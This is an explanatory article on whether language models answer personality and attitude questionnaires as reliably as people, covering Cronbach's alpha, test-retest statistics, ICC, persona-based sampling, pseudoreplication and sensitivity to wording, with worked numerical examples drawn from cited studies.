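# Do Language Models Answer Questionnaires Like People? Comparing Model Reliability with a Human Sample

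## Questionnaires, reliability and what counts as a respondent

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Since the early 2020s, researchers have been giving these models the questionnaires that psychologists use to measure personality, values and attitudes in people, and comparing the answers with human ones. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) review the results in *Large language model psychometrics*, treating this work as a distinct field within psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement.

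One motivation for this work is that companies now deliberately shape the character of their models, and users form expectations of how a given model will behave, so there is demand for a way to describe that character. Another is that survey researchers want a cheap substitute for human respondents. For both purposes, it matters whether a model's answers are as consistent with each other as a person's, and psychologists have standard statistics for measuring this. But most of those statistics describe a sample of respondents, and it is far from obvious what counts as a sample when the respondent is one program that anybody can restart as often as they like.

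### How a personality questionnaire works

A personality questionnaire is a list of short statements, called items, that respondents rate on a scale. For example, a respondent reads "I worry about things" and picks a number, commonly from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A single answer is a poor measure of a trait because it also depends on the item's exact wording and the respondent's mood. Psychologists therefore write many items for the same trait and average the answers into a trait score.

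Agreeing with a forward-keyed item, such as "I worry about things", counts towards neuroticism, while agreeing with a reverse-keyed item, such as "I keep my cool", counts against it. Both examples come from *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026). Before averaging, the researcher flips the reverse-keyed answers, which on a five-point scale means subtracting each from 6. Someone who answers 4 to the first statement and 2 to the second gets 4 and 6 − 2 = 4, a trait score of 4. Someone who ticks 5 for everything gets 5 and 1, which average to 3, the middle of the scale. Reverse keying keeps that second respondent from looking like an extreme worrier. Five of the 56 language models that Meyer and colleagues tested likewise gave the same number to every item of a 300-item inventory.

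Most of this research measures the Big Five, a set of broad human personality traits: openness (curiosity, a taste for ideas and art), conscientiousness (order and persistence), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (trust and cooperation) and neuroticism (a proneness to worry and low mood). The traits came from data and roughly correspond to clusters of items that people tend to answer alike.

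A few inventories come up repeatedly. The IPIP-NEO is a freely available counterpart of the older Revised NEO Personality Inventory and has 300 items, 60 for each trait. The Big Five Inventory (BFI-44) has 44 items and belongs to the lexical tradition, which started from everyday words for character. Its successor, the BFI-2, has 60 items. A trait score of 3.8 on any of these tests means little by itself, so psychologists interpret it by where it falls among the scores of a norm group, a representative sample of people who have taken the same test.

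To give a questionnaire to a model, a researcher sends it a prompt with the instructions, an item and the response options, and records the number it returns. Models usually choose each word partly at random, according to probabilities they have computed, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. The same item can therefore get a 4 the first time and a 3 the next. One complete pass through the questionnaire is called a run. Some researchers, including Meyer and colleagues, send every item in a fresh conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. Others keep the whole questionnaire in a single conversation, which is closer to what a person experiences. This choice determines what some reliability statistics can measure.

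### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is systematic and not noise. The classical model treats each observed score X as a true score T plus an error E that is unrelated to it, which gives

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

These variances are taken across respondents, so reliability depends on the population as well as the test. When people who are nearly identical in the trait take the same questionnaire, its reliability is lower even though they answer just as carefully, because Var(T) is smaller and Var(E) is unchanged.

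Researchers can't observe T directly, so they estimate reliability indirectly. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, distinguishes three types of reliability. Test-retest reliability is agreement between the same respondents' scores on two occasions. Parallel-forms reliability is agreement between two versions of a test that are meant to be equivalent. Internal consistency is how strongly the items of one scale correlate across respondents. Established human instruments commonly reach 0.70 to 0.90, according to Lin, and the BFI-2 has test-retest reliabilities of 0.76 to 0.84 over eight weeks.

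A score is valid if it measures the trait it is named after. Reliability limits validity, because the correlation between a score and any outside criterion cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. A test with a reliability of 0.40 can therefore show a correlation of at most about 0.63, however close the real relationship. High reliability does not guarantee validity. If a model has learned from its training text to favour agreeable answers, it will give them at every retest, and the test-retest coefficient will be very high whether or not the score measures the trait.

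Lin adds a stricter condition from measurement theory. A test is valid only if the respondent really has the attribute and differences in that attribute cause the differences in score. A model may well endorse "I worry about the future", but worry in people involves a self that persists over time and a body that can be harmed, and nobody has shown that a language model has either. Good statistics do not settle whether it does. Ye and colleagues avoid the question by defining a model's "trait" as only a systematic pattern in its answers, with no claim about a psychological state behind it. This is defensible, but it gives up the main reason for using a human test, which was that people already knew what its scores meant.

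### Describing a model and simulating people

Researchers give questionnaires to language models either to assess the models themselves or to simulate human answers. These aims need different evidence, and treating them as one causes many confusions. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj et al., 2026) distinguishes the two, and *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) explains what each requires.

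To describe how a model tends to answer, a researcher has to show that the pattern holds when questions are repeated and reworded, that answers to items measuring the same trait are consistent with each other, and that the score is related to what the model does elsewhere. The researcher needs human data only to compare the model with people, for example to say that it is *more* agreeable than they are. That comparison depends on measurement invariance, which means that the items relate to the trait in the same way in both groups.

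Researchers who use a model to simulate people are making a claim about a human population, so the model's own character is at best a nuisance. The simulated answers have to match the real ones in their average, their spread, how the items group together and how they correlate with other variables. For example, *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas* (2024) set out to replicate published media experiments. For each experiment, it generated as many simulated participants as the original study had human ones, and gave them personas (descriptions of people to answer as) in the proportions the original study reported. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 37 models as stand-ins for Lithuanian respondents in organisational psychology, and concluded that they are useful for cheap pilot studies but cannot replace a human sample.

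A model that gives identical answers in every run is easy to describe but useless as a substitute for a group of people, whose answers would differ.

### Cronbach's alpha

The usual measure of internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha. For a scale of *k* items it is

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_{i}\mathrm{Var}(x_i)}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{total})}\right)$$

where Var(xᵢ) is the variance of the answers to item *i* across respondents, and the total is each respondent's sum over all items, after flipping the reverse-keyed ones. The formula works because the variance of a sum equals the sum of the variances plus twice the sum of the covariances. If the items have nothing to do with one another, the covariances vanish, the fraction equals 1 and alpha is 0. If every respondent gives the same answer to all *k* items, while respondents differ among themselves, the variance of the total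 is *k*² times that of a single item, the fraction equals 1/*k* and alpha is 1.

When all items have the same variance, or the researcher has standardised them, alpha depends only on the number of items and on their mean correlation with one another, r̄:

$$\alpha_{\text{std}} = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1+(k-1)\,\bar r}$$

For ten items, a mean inter-item correlation of 0.20 gives an alpha of 2.0 / 2.8, or about 0.71, which many psychologists would accept. A mean correlation of 0.61 gives 6.1 / 6.49, or about 0.94, which would satisfy nearly all of them. But adding items also raises alpha, and sixty items with a mean correlation of only 0.20 also reach 0.94 (12 / 12.8). The IPIP-NEO has sixty items per trait, so it can have a high alpha even if individual items are quite weakly correlated. Meyer and colleagues use the mean inter-item correlation itself, which does not increase with the length of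 the scale.

Two limits of alpha matter for models. Alpha measures how much items vary together but not why, so a habit of agreeing with everything can raise it just as a trait can. It also requires respondents who differ, because if everyone gives the same answers, every variance in the formula is zero and alpha is undefined.

### When the answers do not vary

Vitali and Banaji (2026) ran into this in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, which replicated a 2019 series of experiments on how people judge somebody who reasons from statistics about gender. The respondent learns that a man and a woman both performed surgery and that Person X considers the man more likely to be a doctor, then rates Person X's judgment on four seven-point scales: fair, just, accurate and intelligent. Alpha requires only multiple items combined into one score, so it can be calculated here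 because the researchers average the four ratings, even though this is not a personality questionnaire.

Alpha was 0.915 for the 199 people in the original study and 0.876 for GPT-4o in 210 runs at temperature 1.0. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the same number of runs and the same temperature, gave the lowest possible rating on all four items in 99.5% of runs. The mean and standard deviation that Vitali and Banaji report are consistent with a single rating of 2 among 840 ratings, with all the others being 1. Their table lists "No variance" instead of a coefficient because at least three of the four items received the same rating in every run, so no correlation between items could be calculated.

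Alpha is missing because the data contain no differences for it to describe. Its absence is not evidence of unreliability, since the respondent could hardly be more repeatable, but it is not evidence of perfect consistency either. A second pilot experiment in the same paper shows more gradually how alpha depends on spread. It used the same four ratings, with a butcher, a construction worker and a firefighter in place of the doctor.

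| Scenario | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: SD | alpha | GPT-4o: SD | alpha | People: SD | alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butcher | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 1.60 | 0.91 |
| Construction worker | 0.31 | 0.80 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 1.67 | 0.94 |
| Firefighter | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 1.62 | 0.90 |

SD is the standard deviation of the averaged score. The human figures barely change between scenarios. In both models, alpha rises with the spread of the runs, so Claude's reliability on the same four scales ranges from poor to excellent depending on the profession. The two highest values likely arose because the runs had split into two groups. Just before the ratings, respondents said whether they themselves thought the man was more likely to hold the job. Claude's runs divided 61 to 39 on the firefighter and GPT-4o's 44 to 56 on the construction worker, while in the other scenarios each model was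 close to unanimous. An alpha of 0.95 here probably reflects how each run answered that earlier question, and it is unclear whether it also reflects a stable attitude.

### Three ways to build a sample

Psychological tests are for judging individuals, but psychologists validate them on groups. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) point out that this makes it unclear whether to treat a language model such as GPT-4 as one individual whose answers vary a little or as a population from which each prompt draws one member. Sühr and colleagues found no agreement on this in the literature, and researchers have since continued to build their samples in different ways.

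The design closest to a human study treats each model as one respondent. Meyer and colleagues compared 56 models with 20,993 people, and Plisiecki and colleagues gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models. In this design, alpha measures whether models that score higher on one item also score higher on the rest. Because alpha describes differences among models, a high value is not evidence that any single model is coherent. Test-retest reliability measures whether the models keep their relative positions when they answer again. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) tests this with five runs of each of nine models, using correlations between runs and an intraclass correlation. The intraclass correlation is roughly the share of the variation in single-run scores that comes from lasting differences between the models.

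A many-models design makes sense only if models differ in lasting ways, and the best evidence that they do comes from outside personality testing. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words five times each on 14 scales such as arousal, concreteness and morality, which gave about 74.9 million ratings. They separated the variance into what all models agree on, each model's general tendency to give high or low numbers, each model's repeatable peculiarities about particular words, and random noise. The peculiarities made up 16.9% of the variance on average, from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for its association with gender. In data simulated without any such peculiarities, the figure was less than 0.033%. A model's peculiarities on one scale also predicted its peculiarities on the others better than other models' peculiarities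 did. These results leave open whether personality items can detect such differences, and Kriegmair and Wulff chose word ratings precisely because they consider human inventories ill-suited to measuring them.

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested 17 models but left out alpha and factor analysis, on the ground that nobody knows how to put together a proper sample of models. This is a strong objection, because there is no register of models to draw from and it is unclear whether three sizes of one model should count as one respondent or three. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) adds that models are not independent of one another. Even so, closely related models can score very differently. On the dimension that best separated the 50 models of Plisiecki and colleagues,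 scores ranged from −10.34 to 8.05. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42, while GPT-5.4-Pro had the lowest score.

A second kind of sample consists of many runs of one model, with each run filling one row of the data. The only source of variation is then the randomness of text generation, and what alpha measures depends on how the researcher asked the questions. If each item was asked in a fresh conversation with a fixed prompt, the answers to items 1 and 2 in run 7 are no more connected than answers from two different runs. The expected correlation between items is therefore zero, and the expected alpha is close to zero, however stable the model's character is. If the whole questionnaire was asked in one conversation, the model predicts later answers from text that includes the earlier ones, so the answers become correlated. Lin regards this consistency as a property of the conversation, because if a superficial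 feature of the prompt determined the first answer, the rest may simply follow it.

Models' answers often vary too little for a factor analysis. When Sühr and colleagues gave the BFI-2 to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 without personas, they could not run one, even at higher temperatures. To get some variation, they had to fix the answer to the first item and let the model continue from there.

Some researchers instead defend repeated runs as retests of a single individual. Jung and colleagues use them this way, with five runs per model. Lin recommends five to a hundred runs and notes that "retest" means something different for models. In people, a retest shows whether a trait lasts over weeks despite changing moods. A model without memory has no moods and is unaffected by the time between runs, so a retest measures how much its answers vary for a given input. With only one respondent, there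 is also no ranking to preserve between tests, so the natural measures are the spread of the scores or the fraction of answers that stay the same.

The remaining option is to give one model many personas and treat each persona as a respondent, with its own row of data. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, are the main advocates of this approach. They put each model through 1,250 administrations with varied short biographies and instructions, and argue that reliability could not be analysed without such variation. Under this approach, reliability describes how consistently the model plays a part. Alpha measures whether the model's answers to related items, such as those on extraversion, rise or fall together when the persona changes. Test-retest reliability would measure whether the model gives the same answers when it is assigned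 the same persona again.

That is close to what one wants to know when using a model to simulate people. It is necessary but not sufficient, and *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier work in which personas built from the demographics of real people produced answers with poor psychometric properties. This approach describes the model itself only indirectly. Jung and colleagues object that the result may depend on which personas the researcher happened to choose. Sühr and colleagues raise the more basic objection that it is unclear how telling a respondent to be someone else affects the validity of a personality test, even when the respondent is human.

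### Why a thousand runs are not a thousand respondents

Generating another run costs almost nothing, so samples of models' answers easily grow larger than any psychologist could afford with people. Lin compares this to an experiment in which one participant reads 40 sentences. All 40 observations come from one person, and analysing them as 40 participants is pseudoreplication. A thousand completions from one model are likewise a thousand draws from a single distribution, with the same parameters and training history behind each one.

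The arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose a researcher wants the average score of language models in general, and tests *m* models with *n* runs each. The variance of the resulting average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{models}}}{m}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{runs}}}{m\,n}$$

where the first term comes from differences between models and the second from differences between runs of the same model. More runs shrink only the second term. Say that models differ with a standard deviation of 0.4 on a five-point scale, and that runs of one model differ with a standard deviation of 0.2 (invented figures, but not outlandish ones). A thousand runs of one model, analysed as a thousand respondents, give a standard error of 0.2 / √1000, about 0.006. The real uncertainty about models in general is still 0.4, over sixty times as large. Ten models with a single run each bring it down to about 0.14. Ten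 answers beat a thousand.

Repeated runs can still be useful. The figure of 0.006 is correct for that one model with that prompt and those settings, and a researcher who only wants to describe the model may need nothing else. It is wrong to apply the figure to other models or to people. It applies even less to people, because the variation between runs comes from random word choice and doesn't reflect differences between people.

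Even different personas simulated on one model should not be treated as independent, according to *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*. Averaging many people's guesses usually gives a good estimate, because their errors differ and partly cancel. Lin cites an experiment in which simulated participants failed to reproduce this "wisdom of crowds" because their errors were not independent.

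The sample size of a study like this depends on what it claims. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* planned 14,130 queries for each of its two prompt conditions, putting 157 items to nine models in two languages, five times each. For a conclusion about how language models differ from one another, the sample size is nine models.

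## Asking the same question twice

The simplest way to test an answer is to ask the same respondent the same question on another occasion. This requires no theory of personality and no second questionnaire. Scoring the result is harder, because the usual statistics can give very different values for the same data.

### Four ways to score a repeat

Exact agreement is the share of answers that are identical on both occasions. It is easy to understand, but it counts a move from 4 to 5 the same as a move from 1 to 5. It can also be high by chance. If nearly everybody picks 3, two unrelated sets of answers will match most of the time.

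Cohen's kappa corrects for luck. It compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement pₑ that would arise if the two occasions were unrelated and each option kept its frequency:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

The retest correlation measures whether respondents who score higher than others the first time also do so the second time. Small changes in individual answers lower it only slightly, and a shift that everybody shares does not lower it at all. If all respondents add a point to their earlier answer, the correlation is still 1.

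ICC(1), the simplest intraclass correlation, does penalise such a shift. It treats the repeats as interchangeable, so there can be any number of them. For *k* repeats it is

$$\text{ICC}(1) = \frac{MS_B - MS_W}{MS_B + (k-1)\,MS_W}$$

where MS_W is the average variance of one respondent's repeated answers, and MS_B is *k* times the variance of the respondents' averages. The result is again the share of variance that comes from lasting differences between respondents.

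Suppose six people rate the same item twice:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Second answer | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Three of the six answers are identical, so exact agreement is 50%. The option frequencies give a chance agreement of 8/36, or 0.22, so kappa is (0.50 − 0.22) / (1 − 0.22), about 0.36. The correlation is 0.89, because the order of the six people hardly changes. MS_B is 2.68 and MS_W is 0.25, which gives an ICC(1) of 2.43 / 2.93, or 0.83. The ICC is lower than the correlation because three people moved up and nobody moved down.

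### People after two weeks, simulations after two runs

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) ran this test on people and on simulations of the same people in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They collected the human answers in summer 2024. The figures here come from the paper's 2026 revision, which uses Claude Opus 5.5.

The 1,052 participants, all US adults, each did a spoken interview of about two hours with an AI interviewer. They then answered core questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running US survey of social attitudes, filled in the BFI-44, and played five economic games for real money. About two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview. The 1,052 participants include only those who returned for this second round, who were 72% of those who finished the first, according to the recruitment firm.

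Each simulation was a prompt containing one participant's interview transcript. A richer version also included the participant's survey answers, except the ones the model had to predict. When the model predicted a Big Five item, the prompt left out every answer on the same trait. Park and colleagues ran both versions twice, with identical settings, for 200 of the participants and compared the results with the same people's retest.

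| Measure | People, two weeks apart | Interview simulation, two runs | Interview and survey simulation, two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSS: same answer, 150 items | 80% | 96% | 95% |
| Big Five: same answer, 44 items | 58% | 92% | 91% |
| Big Five: correlation per person over 44 items | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Big Five: correlation of trait scores across people | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Economic games: same choice, 5 games | 53% | 89% | 87% |

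The simulations were more consistent than the people on every measure. People changed their answers to about two in five personality items after two weeks, while the simulations changed fewer than one in ten.

People look steadier on the GSS than on the BFI-44, and luck explains part of that. Random guessing matches 35% of answers on the GSS items, many of which have few options, but only 20% on a five-point scale. Rescaling both figures so that guessing counts as zero gives about 0.69 for the GSS and 0.48 for the BFI-44, so a real difference remains. (Cohen's kappa would use the actual option frequencies, which would lower both values further.)

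### One retest, several human baselines

Park and colleagues report four different figures for how reliable people are on the Big Five, all from the same two rounds of answers: 0.58, 0.71, 0.88 and 0.95.

The 0.58 figure is exact agreement on single items, the strictest of the four measures. The 0.71 figure also concerns single items, but it correlates each person's 44 answers in the first round with their 44 answers in the second, so a change from 4 to 5 lowers the correlation only slightly.

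The 0.88 is for trait scores, each an average of several items, so much of the noise in single answers cancels out. It is also a correlation across people, so it measures whether those who scored as more extraverted than others still did two weeks later. This comes closest to what psychologists normally mean by test-retest reliability. The value for all 1,052 participants is 0.86.

The 0.95 is also based on trait scores, but the correlation is calculated within each person, between their five scores from the first round and their five from the second, and then averaged over all 1,052 people. This is the easiest of the four measures to score well on. Most people describe themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, so part of the pattern is common to nearly everyone, and a respondent can reproduce that part without preserving what is distinctive about one person.

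Park and colleagues' averaging method raises the average correlation further, because they first apply Fisher's transformation, which stretches the scale near 1. For two people with correlations of 0.99 and 0.50, the plain average is about 0.75, but the Fisher average is 0.92. Correlations over only five scores are often extreme, so the method matters more here than it would over 44 items.

The choice of statistic changes how human-like a simulation appears, and a simulation's score is comparable only with a human benchmark calculated the same way. The interview simulation's trait scores correlate with the real ones at 0.83 when measured within each person, which is 87% of the human benchmark of 0.95. Across people, the correlation is 0.56, which is 65% of the benchmark of 0.86.

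Retest figures also make it possible to correct a correlation for noise. Spearman's correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}}$$

For the trait scores, the corrected correlation is 0.56 / √(0.86 × 0.98), or 0.61. Almost all of the correction is for people's inconsistency, since the simulations barely vary between runs. That inconsistency therefore explains only a small part of the gap between the simulated and real scores.

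### Duplicate items

In *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test using a human personality dataset with three pairs of identically worded items. They had nine models answer in place of the participants. People gave the same answer to both copies about 73% of the time. Seven of the nine models did so more often, including Gemma 4 31B at 99%, while Qwen3.8-27B did so only 54% of the time.

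The exact percentages are weak evidence about personality items in general because they come from only three pairs. They also can't be compared directly with the 58% from the BFI-44, which was measured on different items with a two-week gap. Still, Qwen's result differs from the pattern in Claude Opus 5.5 and shows that a model can also be *less* consistent than people.

Repeating an answer is also a weak form of consistency. Llama 4 Scout gave the same answer both times to about 93% of the repeated questions, yet it agreed with opposing statements more often than people did.

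### Thirty personas, twenty draws each

*Plausible but Not Valid*, the 2026 study of simulated Lithuanian employees, tested the widest range of models. It built personas from the background details of 30 real respondents, such as age, education, job role and sector, but included none of their answers. Each model answered the 68-item questionnaire 20 times per persona. Every run used a new random seed so that the software could not return a stored copy of an earlier response, which would have made the model look perfectly consistent.

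The models' ICC(1) on scale scores, averaged over the scales, ranged from 0.52 for DeepSeek 3.2 to 0.93 for several models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The median was 0.87, and 23 of the 31 models matched or exceeded the human value of 0.78.

The paper describes the human value of 0.78 as a pooled published reference, but cites no study for it and gives no questionnaire or retest interval. The value did not come from the paper's own 263 employees, since the survey has only one set of answers from each. Its size is believable because it falls within the BFI-2's range, but that is a different test with different respondents. The count of 23 depends on this value, though the differences among the models do not. Even with a citation, a coefficient taken from other studies would be a doubtful baseline.

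The ICC is also hard to interpret because a low value can mean either that a model answers inconsistently or that it gives different personas nearly the same answer. GPT-5.4-mini rated the item "I don't like changes" 2 out of 5 in 552 of 560 draws, yet its overall ICC is 0.67, among the lowest in the study. This is probably because it gave nearly every persona the same answer, and reliability falls when respondents barely differ.

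The averages over all models also show that the ICC depends on how much the respondents differ. On this item, the 20 draws for one persona had a standard deviation of 0.21 points, and the personas' average answers had one of 0.55, which implies an ICC of roughly 0.87. The 30 real people had a standard deviation of 0.83. If the personas had differed that much, with the same random variation between draws, the ICC would have been about 0.94.

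A high ICC also doesn't show that the answers are right. One of the 30 people, a 29-year-old woman, had answered 4, the strongest dislike of change in the group. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 2 for her in all 20 draws. Across the models, the average answer for a persona correlated only 0.05 with the real person's answer. The models reliably based their answers largely on one detail in the persona, how relevant the person found the changes at work, which was a poor guide to what people really answered. The models' average answers correlated −0.72 with that detail, while people's answers in the full human sample correlated only −0.14 with it.

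### What a rerun leaves out

All these comparisons set a person's second answer beside a model's second run, as if they were the same kind of event. For a person, the true score T and the error E of the classical model need a third part beside them, a temporary state S such as a bad mood. If the state and the error are unrelated from one occasion to the next, the retest correlation is

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T)+\mathrm{Var}(S)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

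People may also remember their first answers and repeat them, which raises the correlation between the tests, or they may really change, which lowers it. People are more likely to remember their answers after a short interval and to change over a long one, so the human baseline depends on the time between tests. Park and colleagues compared 131 of their GSS items with earlier reliability estimates from panels that re-interviewed people every two years. Their own participants, retested after two weeks, were more consistent than those estimates on 108 of the items.

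A model without memory has none of this, so a rerun leaves only E, the randomness in choosing words. A different prompt is the closest thing a model has to a different day, but a rerun keeps the prompt the same. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, switching the questionnaire from Lithuanian to English moved the average answer to an item by 0.26 points, compared with 0.05 between two repeats. A model's answers can therefore agree closely between reruns and still depend heavily on the prompt.

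The researcher also partly controls E. If a model gives option *c* with probability p_c, two independent runs agree with probability

$$\sum_c p_c^2$$

A model that answers 4 with probability 0.9 and 3 with probability 0.1 agrees with itself 82% of the time. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 changes the odds from 9 to 1 into 3 to 1, and agreement drops to 62.5%. Nothing about the model's apparent character has changed, since 4 is still its preferred answer. (This simple calculation applies to models that answer directly. A model that reasons first also varies in its reasoning, and several recent models ignore the temperature setting or do not offer it.)

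Sampling settings such as temperature can change how often a model repeats its answer, and human retests have no equivalent. This is a good reason to report the settings beside any repeat-agreement figure, and to be careful with claims that a model is "more reliable than people".

### When more consistency is an error

Variation between runs is a nuisance for someone describing a model, but it is easy to reduce by averaging several runs. Averaging raises the reliability of a score just as adding items raises alpha, and the formula for standardised alpha gives the gain, with runs in place of items and ICC(1) in place of r̄. Even DeepSeek 3.2, with an ICC of 0.52, would reach a reliability of about 0.84 with five runs per persona and 0.96 with twenty. Low agreement between reruns is therefore rarely a serious obstacle to describing a model. Sensitivity to the prompt is a larger obstacle, and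 more runs of the same prompt don't reduce it.

Simulating people calls for a different standard. Chidichimo and colleagues count agreement above the human level as an error, just like agreement below it, because real people sometimes change their answers. *Plausible but Not Valid* takes the more traditional view that an ICC above the human value is reassuring, and uses the repeat test to justify running each persona only once in its main comparison. This justification is sound, because it concerns only whether a second run would have changed the results much, but it doesn't make the extra stability human-like.

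The two standards conflict most clearly when researchers score simulations by how often they match a person's answers. A person who, on any given day, answers 4 with probability 0.7 and 3 with probability 0.3 would repeat an answer 0.49 + 0.09 = 58% of the time, which is also the human figure for the BFI-44. A perfect replica, drawing from the same probabilities, would match the person's recorded answer 58% of the time, while a simulation that always answered 4 would match it 70% of the time. The second simulation would score higher even though it doesn't reproduce the variation in the person's answers.

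Human retest agreement is the score a perfect replica would get, but a simulation that guesses well can beat it, so it is not a strict upper limit on a simulation's accuracy. The prompt may also encourage guessing. Park and colleagues told the model to "predict how this person answered the following survey questions", and the best prediction is always the most likely answer. Some of the simulations' extreme consistency may come from that instruction.

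Leaving day-to-day wavering out of a simulation doesn't affect estimates of a group's average opinion, but it does reduce the spread of the answers. For trait scores, the reduction is slight. If the human retest correlation is 0.88, a simulation that perfectly reproduced only the stable part of people's answers would have √0.88, or about 94%, of the human standard deviation.

The damage is much greater in a study of change. Suppose a researcher plans to measure people before and after a training course, and uses simulated respondents to decide how many people to recruit. When both measurements have the same variance σ², the variance of the difference between them is

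$$2\sigma^2(1-r)$$

The variance of the difference between the two measurements is 0.24σ² with the human retest correlation of 0.88 and 0.04σ² with the simulations' correlation of 0.98. For an effect of the same size, researchers who relied on the simulated data would recruit about a sixth of the people the study needs.

Raising the temperature until a simulation repeats its answers as often as people do would match the overall percentage, but probably not the pattern across questions. People answer some questions more consistently than others. The items on which Park and colleagues' participants were less consistent also tended to have lower reliability in the earlier GSS panels, with a correlation of 0.68 across the 131 items. A faithful simulation would have to be less consistent on the same questions as people, and a single temperature setting contains no information about which questions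 those are.

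## Changing the wording, the answer order and the question order

At temperature 0, a model always chooses the most probable word, so two runs of the same prompt agree almost perfectly. The same model may still answer differently when a researcher rephrases an item or reverses the order of the response options.

Psychologists test for this with parallel-forms reliability, also called alternate-form reliability. Rewording the items makes it harder for people to repeat their earlier answers from memory. When the test is given to a model, it shows whether the answers depend on an item's meaning or its wording.

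A model's answers can vary between runs of an identical prompt, and changing the wording or order adds to that variation. If 65% of answers agree after rewording, the new wording had very little effect on a model that repeats 70% of its answers to an identical prompt, but a large effect on one that repeats 99%.

### The first tests on models

Researchers began reversing the response options in 2023. *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023) proposed "option-order symmetry" as a condition for accepting a model's answers to a personality test, meaning that the answers should stay the same when the options are reversed. GPT-2 XL, already an old model then, scored 3.05 for agreeableness with the original order and 3.07 with the reversed one, but the standard deviation fell from 1.68 to 0.59. On a scale from 1 to 5, this means the answers went from mostly extreme to near the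 middle, so two almost identical trait scores can come from very different answers.

In *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023) found that how the questions were presented significantly changed the scores of ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models on every trait. They argued that a personality item has no correct answer, so nobody can tell which presentation gives the true score. The result then depends partly on the researcher's arbitrary choice of presentation. Gupta and colleagues recommended against using such tests on models.

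Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, compared individual answers instead of scores. They turned 39 questionnaires into 693 yes/no questions and gave them to 17 models at temperature 0, with small changes to the prompt. When they replaced the colon at the end of the prompt with a question mark, GPT-4 kept 88% of its answers and the chat version of Llama 2 7B kept only 33%. Some of the lowest figures are low because the model rarely gave a valid answer. Llama 2 13B kept 2% of its answers, but it gave a valid yes or no to only 3% of the questions in the new format.

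Most models kept more than 70% of their answers when "Yes or No" became "No or Yes", compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Shu and colleagues warn that a high percentage is not necessarily a good sign, because a model that agrees with everything keeps all its answers. They assumed, without testing any people, that people would answer the same way in every format.

### Three changes to three questionnaires

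In 2025, Jung and colleagues combined these methods and included human participants in one part of the comparison. They gave 17 models the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory (22 items), the Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale (8 items) and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (30 items). They presented each item in a new conversation and ran each model five times. They then made three separate changes and measured the share of answers that stayed the same.

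GPT-5 reworded each statement, and two researchers corrected the new versions by hand. For example, "It can never be right to kill a human being" became "Taking a human life is always morally wrong". The reversed answer options ran from the highest number to the lowest, with each label keeping its number. The last change, taken from Shu and colleagues, replaced "Your answer:" with "Your answer?".

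Only the rewording could reasonably change a careful reader's answer, and a few of the new versions differ in meaning. For example, "Justice is the most important requirement for a society" became "For a good society, justice is essential". Someone who puts kindness above justice could reject the first statement and accept the second. Jung and colleagues expected small shifts like this, so they recruited 150 people in the United States to answer both versions, and 144 remained after six failed an attention check. They based quotas for age and education on census figures because both predict reading comprehension.

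### When does a model count as unusual?

Every participant has a consistency score, the share of answers that stayed the same between the two versions. Q1 is the score that a quarter of the participants fall below, and Q3 is the score that a quarter exceed. The difference between them is the interquartile range, IQR. Jung and colleagues treat a model as an outlier if its score lies outside these boundaries:

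$$Q_1 - 1.5 \times \text{IQR} \qquad\text{and}\qquad Q_3 + 1.5 \times \text{IQR}$$

Suppose Q1 is 0.55 and Q3 is 0.75 (invented numbers). The IQR is then 0.20, so the boundaries are 0.55 − 0.30 = 0.25 and 0.75 + 0.30 = 1.05. A model that keeps 30% of its answers would pass, although three quarters of the people kept at least 55% of theirs. With these numbers, no model could fail for being too consistent, because a share cannot exceed 1.

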